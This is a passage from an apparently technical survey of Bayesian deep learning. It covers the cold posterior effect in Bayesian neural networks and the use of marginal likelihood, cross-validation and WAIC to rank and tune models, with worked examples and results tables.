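They found more problems with the prior. When they drew random weights for ResNet-20 from it, each resulting network typically assigned most of the probability to the same few classes for nearly every CIFAR-10 image. The average over 100 draws was close to uniform, so the prior favoured no class overall, but hardly any of the individual functions looked like plausible image classifiers. In fully connected networks, adding layers or neurons lowered the best temperature, as one would expect if the prior does more harm in larger models.

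Wilson and Izmailov replied that this concentration on a few classes comes from the chosen prior variance, and that a modest amount of data corrects even a badly scaled prior. The prior's scale affects the network's confidence through the softmax function. If one class scores 8 higher than another, the odds between them are about 3,000 to 1, and dividing all scores by 8 reduces the odds to 2.7 to 1. However, rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms doesn't change its predicted labels, so a smaller variance makes a random network less confident without making its labels more varied. Wenzel and colleagues also tried prior variances between 0.001 and 10, and a temperature well below 1 worked best for each of them.

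### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without data augmentation

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with far more computation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the loss surface and removes simulation errors with an accept-or-reject step. They used all the training data at every step and ran HMC on 512 specialised processors. A single sample for CIFAR-10 took about an hour, and the whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes through the data.

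The experiments did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes a network's output for one image depend on the other images in the batch. Data augmentation and batch normalisation both make it unclear what the likelihood is.

The CIFAR-10 results of the two studies compare as follows:

| | Wenzel and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
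|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000, with augmentation | 40,960, without augmentation |
| Prior variance of each weight | 1 | 0.2 |
| Networks averaged | 27 | 720 |
| Accuracy of one SGD network | 92.22% | 83.44% |
| Accuracy of the posterior at $T=1$ | 87.46% (Izmailov and colleagues' rerun) | 89.64% |

In the second study the posterior at $T=1$ beat SGD by more than six percentage points. It also beat an ensemble that averaged the predictions of 50 separately trained SGD networks and reached 88.49 per cent. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and $T=1$ had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss.

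To find the source of the disagreement, they ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.46 to 91.12 per cent with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.93 to 85.20 per cent without. Replacing batch normalisation did not change this pattern. They concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of augmentation.

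That conclusion fits the CIFAR-10 results but cannot explain the film-review results, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use augmentation there. The sampler's settings seem to matter in that case. Wenzel and colleagues reported about 81 per cent accuracy at $T=1$, and Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5 per cent from the same code with its default settings.

HMC beat an SGD network trained without data augmentation, which engineers normally use. An SGD network trained with augmentation scored 92.22 per cent, compared with HMC's 89.64 per cent, although that network also had more training images. So the experiment shows that the ordinary posterior can predict well, but not that it predicts as well as SGD does in normal use.

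### Changing the prior at $T=1$

Izmailov and colleagues then varied the prior variance, using shorter runs of 40 samples. Very small variances made the predictions worse, while large ones did little harm. The posterior outperformed the SGD network on both datasets at every variance they tried.

They suggest that a wide prior makes nearly every sampled network very confident, and that increasing the prior's variance further changes little once the class probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Averaging the predictions of overconfident networks can still give sensible probabilities if the networks disagree. On some test images they did disagree, with some sampled networks nearly certain of the right class and others nearly certain of a wrong one.

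The architecture probably helps too. The layers that replaced batch normalisation divide their inputs by the inputs' typical size, so multiplying the preceding weights by a constant has almost no effect on the layers' output. The film-review network has no such layers and was also robust, so they can only be part of the reason.

On the film reviews they also compared three shapes of prior with similar variances:

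| Prior | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.304 | 0.024 |

The calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from the actual share of correct answers. The logistic distribution, which produces extreme weights more often than the Gaussian, did slightly better on all three measures. With only one run per prior, differences this small may be due to chance.

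These results partly answer the objection that the prior is arbitrary. Any of these shapes, and any variance in a wide range, gives nearly the same accuracy on new data from the same source. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters much more than the prior over weights. However, they compared only priors that were centred on zero and treated the weights as independent, so the experiment does not cover every reasonable prior.

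Robustness also did not extend to other data sources. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for the SGD ensemble. In a smaller experiment on noisy MNIST digits, lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap to SGD, but none of the prior variances tested at $T=1$ did.

### How augmentation weakens the likelihood

Suppose that training shows the network $K$ altered versions of each image, $x_{i1},\dots,x_{iK}$. The usual loss averages over them, which corresponds to the log-likelihood

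$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y_i\mid x_{ik},w)$$

Each version counts as $1/K$ of an observation. If the versions were independent images, each should count as a full observation, so the modeller would have to multiply the sum by $K$, which means setting $T=1/K$. Because the versions are not independent, the right factor lies somewhere between 1 and $K$, and Bayes' rule does not determine its value.

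This explains the rerun of Wenzel and colleagues' code rather well. Augmentation added only half a percentage point to the accuracy of the network with batch normalisation at $T=1$, but almost six points at $T=0.1$. The ordinary posterior, at $T=1$, gave the extra images too little weight for the network to learn much from them.

Training on less data can also produce the effect, even without augmentation. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, first confirmed that augmentation produces it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Without augmentation, $T=1$ was close to the best temperature on both full datasets. When they trained on random subsets of SVHN, still without augmentation, the effect returned and grew stronger as the subsets shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. They kept the number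 of training steps the same, so shorter training does not explain the effect.

The effect appears only in the small subsets, not in the full dataset. The prior has more influence when there is less data, so Noci and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the prior is at fault. Label quality alone cannot explain the difference, because labels in the subsets are as clean as those in the full dataset.

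The experiments cooled the whole posterior, which leaves its peak where it was. Cooling therefore helped by removing probability from the many weight settings around the peak, not by shifting the balance between prior density and fit at the peak. A toy experiment suggests that those settings can make the average prediction more complicated. The data came from two overlapping clouds of points, and the best boundary between the classes was a straight line. With 32 training points, the average prediction of a small network had a more complicated boundary at $T=1$ than at $T=0.01$. A prior that favours simple functions individually can still have this effect, as in the tanh networks with large weights.

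Noci and colleagues describe work by Fortuin and colleagues, who found that priors that give extreme weights more probability reduced the cold posterior effect and improved predictions in fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, these priors removed the effect but improved predictions less. Priors that correlate neighbouring weights improved the predictions of convolutional networks, but the effect remained.

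### Models that expect too much label noise

Another explanation concerns the likelihood. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues that common Bayesian networks imply far more label noise than benchmark datasets contain. Someone who learns that one person labelled an MNIST digit as a 7 will be almost sure that the next person would do the same, but a Bayesian network with a standard prior may assign that a lower probability.

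A single image is enough to show the problem. Let $q$ be the unknown share of people who would call it a 7, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After $k$ labels of 7 out of $n$, the probability that the next label is also a 7 is

$$\frac{k+T}{n+2T}$$

After one label of 7, the model's predicted probability that the next person will disagree is 33 per cent at $T=1$, 8 per cent at $T=0.1$ and 1 per cent at $T=0.01$. Anyone who trusts the labels will prefer a cold posterior here.

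Adlam and colleagues tested the idea in Gaussian process regression with 100 data points and a known noise level of $\sigma=0.1$. When the model used the correct noise level, $T=1$ gave the lowest log loss. The best temperature was below 1 when the model used $\sigma=1$ and above 1 when it used $\sigma=0.01$. Cooling the whole posterior doesn't change the mean prediction of a Gaussian regression, so all the improvement was in the predicted uncertainty.

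In classification, by contrast, cooling can change the predicted class. Adlam and colleagues trained the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and log loss. They sampled the function values directly, so SGD noise did not affect this result.

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, traces the clean labels to how people build datasets. In his model, $S$ people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if all of them agree. If each of them says "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1, three people all say "cat" with probability 0.729 and disagree with probability 0.27. In general, the likelihood of an accepted label is

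$$p(y\mid x,w)^S$$

which is the ordinary likelihood at temperature $1/S$. On this view a cold posterior corrects a likelihood that ignores how the images were selected.

The experiments support the theory only in part. In the Galaxy Zoo 2 dataset, about 50 volunteers labelled each galaxy image. Aitchison trained one set of networks on randomly chosen images and another on the images where the volunteers agreed most. As the temperature fell, the test error dropped by a factor of about three on the high-agreement images but by only about 20 per cent on the random ones. Both sets had the same augmentation, so augmentation alone cannot explain the difference.

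He then used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. Networks trained on one label per image benefited greatly from cooling, while those trained on all 50 hardly benefited. As Aitchison points out, this is almost guaranteed, because 50 labels strengthen the likelihood much as a low temperature does. In the single-image example, 50 unanimous labels reduce the expected disagreement at $T=1$ from 33 to 2 per cent. Adding random errors to the labels is a more demanding test. As the share of wrong labels grew, the cold posterior effect disappeared and then reversed.

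Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 or SVHN without augmentation, although both datasets are carefully selected. This is the main evidence against the theory that careful selection explains the effect. They also simulated selection by using copies of a trained network as the labellers. Selecting only the training images did not produce the effect, but selecting the test images as well did. Aitchison had found the same in a Gaussian process. Careful selection can therefore make cooling useful, but mostly when the test images are also unusually clear.

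### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the cold posterior effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should.

Plummer's formula for the response to temperature makes this plausible. With $\beta=1/T$ applied to the likelihood, taking the log-likelihood itself as the quantity of interest gives

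$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb E_\beta\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]=\mathrm{Var}_\beta\big(\log p(D\mid w)\big)\ge 0$$

Cooling the posterior always improves the sampled networks' average fit to the training data. If it also improves predictions on test data, the posterior at $T=1$ was underfitting, because both the training fit and the test predictions could still be improved.

Augmentation that undercounts the images, a likelihood designed for noisy labels, and a prior dominated by unsuitable functions can each make a posterior underfit. A theorist who knows only that cooling helped cannot tell which of these to correct.

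### Replacing the temperature with a prior

Wilson and Izmailov claimed that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood, but Wenzel and colleagues rejected the argument. One difficulty is that class probabilities raised to the power $1/T$ no longer add up to one. Zhang nevertheless argues that tempered posteriors are valid Bayesian posteriors, with a prior and a likelihood that both depend on $T$.

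For classification, some algebra shows how this can work. Write $p_k$ for the probability that the network gives to class $k$ on a training image with label $y$. Then

$$p_y^{1/T}=\frac{p_y^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}\;\times\;\sum_k p_k^{1/T}$$

The fraction is a proper likelihood because it sums to one over the classes. The remaining factor does not depend on the label, so it can be treated as part of the prior. It equals 1 when the network gives all the probability to one class and is small when the network spreads probability evenly across classes. With two classes at 50 per cent each and $T=0.1$, it is 0.002. A cold posterior is therefore the same distribution over weights as an ordinary posterior whose prior penalises uncertain predictions on the training images.

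Under this equivalence, predictions for new images would have to use the sharpened probabilities in the fraction, but people who use cold posteriors normally predict with the original $p_k$. The prior also depends on the training images and becomes more demanding with each one added, which makes it hard to regard as a belief about weights held before seeing any data.

Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tried to build a usable prior that favours confident predictions. They first showed that widening an ordinary Gaussian prior is not enough. It makes networks sampled from the prior more confident, but after training on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20 posterior at $T=1$ had low confidence at every prior variance. At low temperatures, the posterior could reach 99 per cent confidence even when networks sampled from the prior spread their probability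 almost evenly over the ten classes.

They therefore worked with the Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for class probabilities. Its density is proportional to

$$\prod_k p_k^{\,\alpha-1}$$

and values of $\alpha$ below 1 favour confident predictions. In the single-image example, this prior with $\alpha=T$ and an ordinary likelihood gives exactly the same predictions as a uniform prior at temperature $T$.

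Networks are harder to handle because the sampler moves through weights rather than probabilities. When one of two classes leads by a score of $z$, the density grows like $e^{(1-\alpha)z}$. Larger scores are always more probable, so the total probability can become infinite. Marek and colleagues show that the resulting posterior is not a valid distribution. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided this problem with an approximation that matched the cold posterior's accuracy, but Marek and colleagues found that it also changes the likelihood. Their own prior, DirClip, caps the density. With this prior and $T=1$, their networks nearly matched a cold posterior's performance.

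DirClip restores the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, but the modeller has to choose $\alpha$ and the ceiling instead of the temperature. The sampler can become unstable when the prior overwhelms the data, and starting from a trained network helps prevent this. DirClip's main benefit is that its assumption is easier to judge, because people who know how a dataset was labelled can say whether its labels are reliable, but few could say whether $T$ should be 0.1 or 0.01.

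### When more data make the temperature irrelevant

More data can remove the temperature's influence on a prediction, but only where the data determine that prediction. In the one-weight network with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1, cooling the likelihood from $T=1$ to $T=0.1$ reduces the posterior standard deviation of the weight from 0.30 to 0.10 after ten labels, and from 0.03 to 0.01 after 1,000 labels. Both values after 1,000 labels are negligible next to the noise in a new label, which has a standard deviation of 1.

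The result changes if the temperature also scales the predicted noise, as it does in Adlam and colleagues' regression. Suppose the model assumes $\sigma=1$ but the true value is 0.1. With unlimited data, the mean prediction becomes exact, but the model still predicts a variance of 1 for new labels when the actual variance is 0.01. The best temperature is then 0.01, and more data does not bring it closer to 1.

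Cooling the whole posterior and cooling only the likelihood have different effects in directions that the data don't determine. In the model where the data determine only $w_1+w_2=1$, the standard deviation of $w_1$ levels off at 0.71 as data accumulate. Cooling only the likelihood leaves this limit unchanged, but cooling the whole posterior to $T=0.1$ lowers it to 0.22 because the prior becomes narrower too. Two researchers who both report "$T=0.1$" can therefore disagree about the uncertainty for inputs such as (1, 0), however much data they have.

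Image classifiers have features of all these cases. A larger dataset has more images, but usually still only one label per image. It reduces uncertainty about a particular image only to the extent that the network treats that image like others it was trained on, which depends on the prior over functions.

### Which choices changed accuracy

The table lists the measured effects. The first four rows give the range across the two normalisation methods in Izmailov and colleagues' rerun on CIFAR-10.

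| Change | Effect on accuracy | Effect on log loss or calibration |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ from 1 to 0.1, with augmentation | Up 3.7 to 4.2 points | Log loss down 0.09 to 0.12 |
| $T$ from 1 to 0.1, without augmentation | Down 1.7 to 3.4 points | Log loss up 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Adding augmentation at $T=1$ | Up 0.5 to 1.2 points | Log loss down 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Adding augmentation at $T=0.1$ | Up 5.9 to 8.8 points | Log loss down 0.20 to 0.26 |
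| Shape of the prior, film reviews | Range of 0.6 points | Log loss range of 0.013; calibration error range of 0.005 |
| Lower $T$, galaxies with agreed labels (Aitchison) | Error down about threefold | Log loss down about threefold |
| Lower $T$, galaxies chosen at random (Aitchison) | Error down about 20% | Log loss down about 20% |
| Lower $T$ for the whole posterior, Gaussian process regression (Adlam and colleagues) | Mean prediction unchanged | Predicted variance multiplied by $T$ |

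Lowering the temperature by the same amount helps when images are augmented and hurts when they are not, so temperature and augmentation have to be judged together. The shape of the prior mattered about a tenth as much. In regression, temperature changed only the stated uncertainty. With HMC on the film reviews, the effect was also mixed but milder, as temperatures below 1 slightly improved calibration but worsened accuracy and log loss.

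### What follows for networks trained by gradient descent

Although HMC performs well, the ordinary posterior ($T=1$) cannot explain why the single network produced by SGD predicts as well as it does. Izmailov and colleagues report that single networks from this posterior are worse than networks trained by SGD, and that HMC overtakes SGD only through averaging. On MNIST digits with heavy added noise, a single HMC sample classified about 20 per cent correctly and an SGD network nearly 60 per cent.

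HMC and SGD also differ in the classes they predict for individual images. On the normal CIFAR-10 test images, one HMC run chose the same class as the other two runs combined for 94.0 per cent of the images. A single SGD network agreed with HMC on 85.5 per cent, and averaging 50 SGD networks raised the agreement to 91.5 per cent. Much of the difference therefore comes from variation between single networks.

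A very cold posterior is a better candidate for a model of SGD. At $T=0.001$, HMC was about as robust to noisy digits as SGD. Mingard and colleagues likewise needed a noise variance as low as 0.002 to match the functions that SGD found. Low temperatures concentrate the posterior on weights with very low training loss, where gradient descent also ends up. The cold posterior effect is therefore less damaging to a theory of SGD than to the use of Bayes' rule as a training method. However, the theorist must justify the low temperature by how SGD behaves rather than by beliefs about label noise.

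Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether SGD succeeds because of a good starting point that sampling would destroy. They trained ResNet-20 with SGD, switched to posterior sampling for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back. The network recovered its original accuracy, so SGD could still find a good solution from where sampling had left the weights. This gives some support to theories that explain generalisation by large regions of good weights.

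Temperature also affects networks trained without sampling. Aitchison used SGD to train a network without batch normalisation, with a loss whose minimum is the peak of a tempered posterior. Strengthening the likelihood relative to the prior greatly improved the network's predictions. Here the temperature only sets the strength of weight decay, through the ratio of noise to prior variance. Aitchison notes that practitioners already use much weaker weight decay than a sensible prior at $T=1$ would imply. They chose those values by checking predictions on held-out data, so a theorist who infers the temperature from standard training settings is using a number chosen partly from earlier test results.

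## Ranking and tuning models by marginal likelihood

Practitioners who tune weight decay on held-out data are choosing the ratio of noise variance to prior variance that best predicts that data. A Bayesian can choose the ratio from the training data alone, by keeping the setting with the highest marginal likelihood. This is the standard reply to the charge that priors and noise levels are arbitrary, but it works only if the settings with the highest marginal likelihood also predict well.

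### Best fit times Occam factor

The physicist David MacKay proposed this method for neural networks in the early 1990s, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*. He counts the architecture, the noise model and the prior as parts of the model, so two networks that differ only in the width of the prior are different models.

Suppose a model has one weight with a uniform prior over an interval of width $\Delta_0$, and the posterior has a single peak at $\hat w$ with width $\Delta$. The marginal likelihood is then roughly the height of the peak times its width:

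$$p(D)\approx p(D\mid\hat w)\times\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_0}$$

The first factor is the best fit the model can achieve. The second is the Occam factor, named after Occam's razor, the principle that explanations should not be needlessly complicated. If a weight's prior runs from −10 to 10 and its posterior is 0.1 wide, the Occam factor is 0.005, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by 5.3 nats. Adding the weight therefore raises the marginal likelihood only if it improves the log likelihood of the best fit by more than 5.3 nats. A weight that the data leave undetermined has a posterior as wide as its prior, so its Occam factor is 1 and there is no penalty. Because the penalty depends on how much the data narrow the distribution of the weights, a network can be large without incurring it.

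The method of choosing a prior by maximising the marginal likelihood is called empirical Bayes. For a model that is linear in its weights, MacKay's conditions for the best prior variance and noise variance are

$$\alpha^2=\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}{\gamma},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i;\hat w)\big)^2}{n-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\rho}$$

As before, $s_j$ is the sum of squared inputs along one direction in weight space and $\rho=\sigma^2/\alpha^2$. Each term of $\gamma$ is close to 1 if the data determine that direction and close to 0 if the prior does, so $\gamma$ is an effective number of weights. If a model with 50 well-determined weights fits 100 labels with squared errors that add up to 5, the noise variance is estimated as 5/(100 − 50) = 0.1. Dividing by 100 would give 0.05, which is too low because it ignores the noise that the weights have fitted. The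 new values change the fit, so the modeller repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

MacKay tested the idea on about a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on one interpolation problem. Networks with high marginal likelihood had low test error, while those that fitted the training data best did not predict best. This relationship between marginal likelihood and test error was much weaker when he used one weight-decay rate for all the weights, a prior poorly suited to the problem. He acknowledged that nobody had yet established a theoretical link between marginal likelihood and generalisation error.

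MacKay and *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) both note that ranking models by marginal likelihood alone assumes they were equally plausible beforehand. If they were not, the modeller also has to choose a prior probability for each model and multiply it by that model's marginal likelihood.

### Support and inductive bias

Wilson and Izmailov call the datasets that a model can produce its support, and the relative probabilities of those datasets its inductive biases. A straight-line model has too little support, so if the true function is curved, its posterior settles on a wrong function however much data arrive. A model that spreads its probability too evenly needs a great deal of data to find a good function.

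Wilson and Izmailov give the example of fitting airline passenger numbers with a straight line, a cubic, or a polynomial of degree 10,000. They prefer the last, because some setting of its coefficients surely describes reality better than any line or cubic, but they add that the modeller would have to choose the prior on the coefficients carefully. On this view, the number of weights does not matter by itself. Much depends on the prior, however, so it is important to know how sensitive the marginal likelihood is to it.

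### What a wide prior costs

In the one-weight network with noise variance 1 and 1,000 labels that average 1, raising the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 changes the estimated weight from 0.99999 to 0.9999999. The log marginal likelihood falls by 2.3 nats, the logarithm of 10, because the prior density near the estimate is a tenth of what it was. With 1,000 well-determined weights, the same widening lowers the log marginal likelihood by 2,303 nats. This corresponds to odds of 10<sup>1000</sup> to 1 against the model with the wider prior, although its predictions are practically identical to those of the original.

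This is harmless if both models have the same prior, but it can decide a comparison between a simple model and a flexible one. Statisticians call the problem the Lindley–Bartlett paradox, after Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett, who described it in 1957. Suppose 100 measurements with noise variance 1 average 0.3, which is three standard errors from zero. One model says that the true mean is exactly zero. The other gives it a Gaussian prior centred on zero:

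| Prior standard deviation of the mean | Estimated mean | Odds from the marginal likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 8.6 to 1 against zero |
| 10 | 0.300 | 1.1 to 1 for zero |
| 100 | 0.300 | 11 to 1 for zero |

The estimate hardly changes, but the odds reverse. More data does not prevent this if the average stays three standard errors from zero. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a million such measurements, the odds are again 11 to 1 for zero, although an ordinary significance test would reject zero as firmly as before.

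Neural networks have many weights that the data do not determine, so the figure of 2.3 nats per weight need not apply to them. In a ReLU network without bias terms, for example, a prior ten times wider gives the same marginal likelihood under a 0–1 likelihood, because rescaling the weights does not change the predicted labels. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a single weight $w$, where the data are Gaussian with mean $\sin w$. Widening a uniform prior on $w$ adds values that fit the data badly, but it also adds values that fit as well as the best earlier ones. The proportion of each stays about constant, so the marginal likelihood stays roughly the same.

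However, researchers can rarely calculate the marginal likelihood of a large network, so many use the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to one peak of the posterior. In the $\sin w$ example it misses the other peaks, so its estimate of the log marginal likelihood wrongly falls by 2.3 nats when the prior is made ten times wider. For a network, such an estimate can make the ranking depend on the prior's width even where the true marginal likelihood would not.

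### Why early predictions count too much

Even an exact marginal likelihood measures something other than generalisation. It is a product of predictions, each made after seeing only the earlier examples:

$$\log p(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D_{i-1})$$

Here $D_{i-1}$ again contains the examples before the $i$-th. Generalisation depends only on the next prediction, made after all $n$ examples. A model with a vague prior can predict the first few examples so badly that good later predictions do not make up for it.

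Lotfi and colleagues think the marginal likelihood is right for testing fixed hypotheses. General relativity, for example, was incompatible with most other orbits Mercury could have had, so the high probability it gave the observed orbit in advance counts in its favour. But someone choosing a model to train wants to know how well it will predict after training.

In their clearest example, the marginal likelihood can be computed exactly. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, and compared a model that allowed all nine with one that allowed only three. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller one. On average, the larger model predicted better from about the fiftieth point onwards, but its marginal likelihood stayed lower until about 300 points.

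The cause was a badly scaled prior. The true coefficients had a standard deviation of $1/d^2$ for frequency $d$, but the prior set it to 1 for every frequency, making it 81 times too wide at the ninth. With the correct prior, the nine-frequency model predicted well from both small and large datasets. The low marginal likelihood here reflected a real fault, which made the model less accurate when it had little data. But a modeller who responded by choosing three frequencies would have ended up with worse predictions.

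Lotfi and colleagues also ranked 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy when the prior variance was 0.01, but negatively when it was 10, and more strongly so when it was 1,000. Changing the prior variance had little effect on test accuracy. Lotfi and colleagues estimated marginal likelihood with the Laplace approximation, so the result shows that the usual estimate is unreliable, but not how the exact marginal likelihood would rank the same networks.

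Tuning the prior variance by marginal likelihood restored the positive relationship across all 25 networks. Among the plain convolutional networks, however, the relationship was still negative with one variance for the whole network, and a separate variance for each layer worked better. MacKay had found the same advantage for separate variances. There is no rule for how many such numbers to tune, and tuning too many causes a different failure. Lotfi and colleagues let a small neural network set the mean of a Gaussian process prior and trained it to maximise the marginal likelihood. The prior mean fitted the training data, but predictions outside the training range were confident and wrong.

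### Leaving out the early predictions

Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first $m-1$ terms from the sum:

$$\log p(D_{\ge m}\mid D_{<m})=\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D_{i-1})$$

The conditional marginal likelihood treats the posterior after $m-1$ examples as a new prior and scores it on the rest. In the one-weight network, widening the prior tenfold lowers the log score by 2.3 nats when all 1,000 labels are scored. Scoring only the labels after the first ten reduces this drop to less than 0.001 nats, because the first ten have already overridden the vague prior.

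The conditional version favoured the nine-frequency model. It was also positively related to the test accuracy of the 25 networks at every prior variance, although it was too low for the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident. Rescaling their confidence largely removed this discrepancy. In another experiment, where the model assumed too much label noise, the ordinary marginal likelihood was a poor guide to one setting of a Gaussian process kernel, but the conditional version still followed test performance. Both worked when the noise level was correct. So if the modeller fixes the noise level wrongly, using the ordinary marginal likelihood can lead to a bad choice for one part of the prior.

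The remedy adds another choice for the modeller, the value of $m$. It also does not prevent overfitting, since someone who tunes thousands of numbers can fit the later examples as easily as the early ones.

In *On Bayesian Model Selection* (2024), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Andreas Kirsch asks why anyone should prefer the conditional marginal likelihood to an ordinary validation loss. Much like cross-validation, it scores predictions on examples the model has not yet seen, but the model keeps learning as it goes through them. That suits a system that will go on learning in use. Most networks stay fixed after training, and for them a validation loss measures the relevant quantity directly. Kirsch points out that in Lotfi and colleagues' experiments the validation loss followed generalisation more closely than the conditional marginal likelihood did. He also found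 that they had computed a validation loss by mistake in the network experiments in the first version of their paper, which they corrected in the second.

Kirsch then compared three linear models with 64 weights and different prior widths and noise levels. With up to 500 training examples, the marginal likelihood did not identify the model that predicted best. The conditional marginal likelihood, which conditioned on half the data, identified it only after about 400 examples. He concludes that all these criteria can fail when data are scarce and that they agree when data are plentiful. For a neural network, however, agreement may require an impractical amount of data.

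He also describes a 2020 result by Fong and Holmes relating the criteria. If the order of the examples does not matter, the log marginal likelihood equals a sum of cross-validation scores, one for each possible number of held-out examples, from one to the whole dataset. Ordinary cross-validation uses only one of these scores. Fong and Holmes recommend starting the sum after a preparatory phase, such as the first 10 or 50 per cent of the data, especially when the prior is vague or the model is wrong.

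### Cross-validation and WAIC

Watanabe proves that the disagreement can persist with unlimited data. He considers regular models, in which the data determine every weight, and asks which prior each method selects from a family. Changing the prior from $p_1$ to $p_2$ changes the log marginal likelihood by approximately

$$\log\frac{p_2(\hat w)}{p_1(\hat w)}$$

where $\hat w$ is the best-fitting weight setting. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore selects the prior with the highest density at $\hat w$, which in general is not the one that gives the lowest expected loss on new data.

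Two other methods do select that prior as the data grow. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each example from all the others and averages the losses. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) avoids the repeated fitting. It takes the loss of the averaged prediction on the training data and adds a penalty:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_{w}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]$$

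The variance is over the posterior. If the probability assigned to an example varies more across posterior draws, the fit to that example is less trustworthy and the penalty is larger.

In Watanabe's example, the data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has to learn both. The prior on the precision (1 divided by the variance) has mean $2/a$, where the modeller chooses $a$. As the number of data points grows, the value of $a$ that maximises the marginal likelihood approaches 2, which makes the prior mean of the precision equal to its true value of 1. Cross-validation selects a larger value. Watanabe gives its limit as 4, but repeating the calculation with the prior he states gives 5. A larger $a$ favours a higher variance, which protects the predictions against underestimating the noise.

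The disagreement has very little effect on the loss here. The expected loss with $a=2$ exceeds the loss with $a=5$ by about $2.25/n^2$ nats, or 0.0002 after 100 examples, whereas having to learn the mean and variance adds about 0.01. In regular models generally, the effect of the prior on the average loss shrinks like $1/n^2$, so choosing the wrong prior matters mainly when data are scarce.

Watanabe also ran an experiment with scarce data, fitting quadratic curves to 20 points in each of 200 trials. Here a number $b$ sets the shape of the prior on the noise precision, and the best value among the candidates was 0.5:

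| Method | Average $b$ selected | Average generalisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.75 | 0.117 |
| WAIC | 0.92 | 0.116 |
| Marginal likelihood | 2.23 | 0.125 |
| A single held-out set | 1.96 | 0.143 |

The prior with $b=0.5$ does not integrate to a finite number, so it has no meaningful marginal likelihood and could not have been selected that way. Selecting by marginal likelihood still did better than using a single held-out set. The errors varied by around 0.1 between trials, so the gap between 0.117 and 0.125 is weak evidence. The theorem also does not apply to neural networks, because they are not regular models.

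### How much of the explanation tuning supplies

When a modeller tunes only a few numbers, the tuning can explain little of the model's success. Suppose a theorist tries 1,000 combinations of prior width and noise level and keeps the one with the highest marginal likelihood. Before seeing any data, the theorist could instead have chosen a single mixture prior that gives each combination a probability of 1/1,000. This mixture has at least a thousandth of the best combination's marginal likelihood, so its log marginal likelihood is at most 6.9 nats lower. Random guessing on 10,000 two-class labels has a log marginal likelihood of −6,931 nats. If the tuned model predicts most of those labels correctly and confidently, the mixture would keep nearly all of its advantage over guessing.

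This largely answers the objection that the overall width and noise level are arbitrary. Two theorists who disagree about them can both adopt the mixture and use the data to settle the disagreement. The argument weakens as the number of tuned settings grows. For 1,000 tuned settings with ten possible values each, the same calculation allows a gap of 2,303 nats, and the tuning may then provide most of the explanation. Lotfi and colleagues' trained prior mean is an extreme case.

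Tuning cannot settle choices that the data don't inform. In the earlier model where the data determine only $w_1+w_2$, prior variances of 1 and 1 give the same marginal likelihood as 1.8 and 0.2, because both pairs add to 2. Yet the two priors lead to different predictions at the input (1, 0). Cross-validation cannot separate them either, because every held-out input, like every training input, is (1, 1). A modeller who requires equal variances will get a definite answer, but only because of that requirement.

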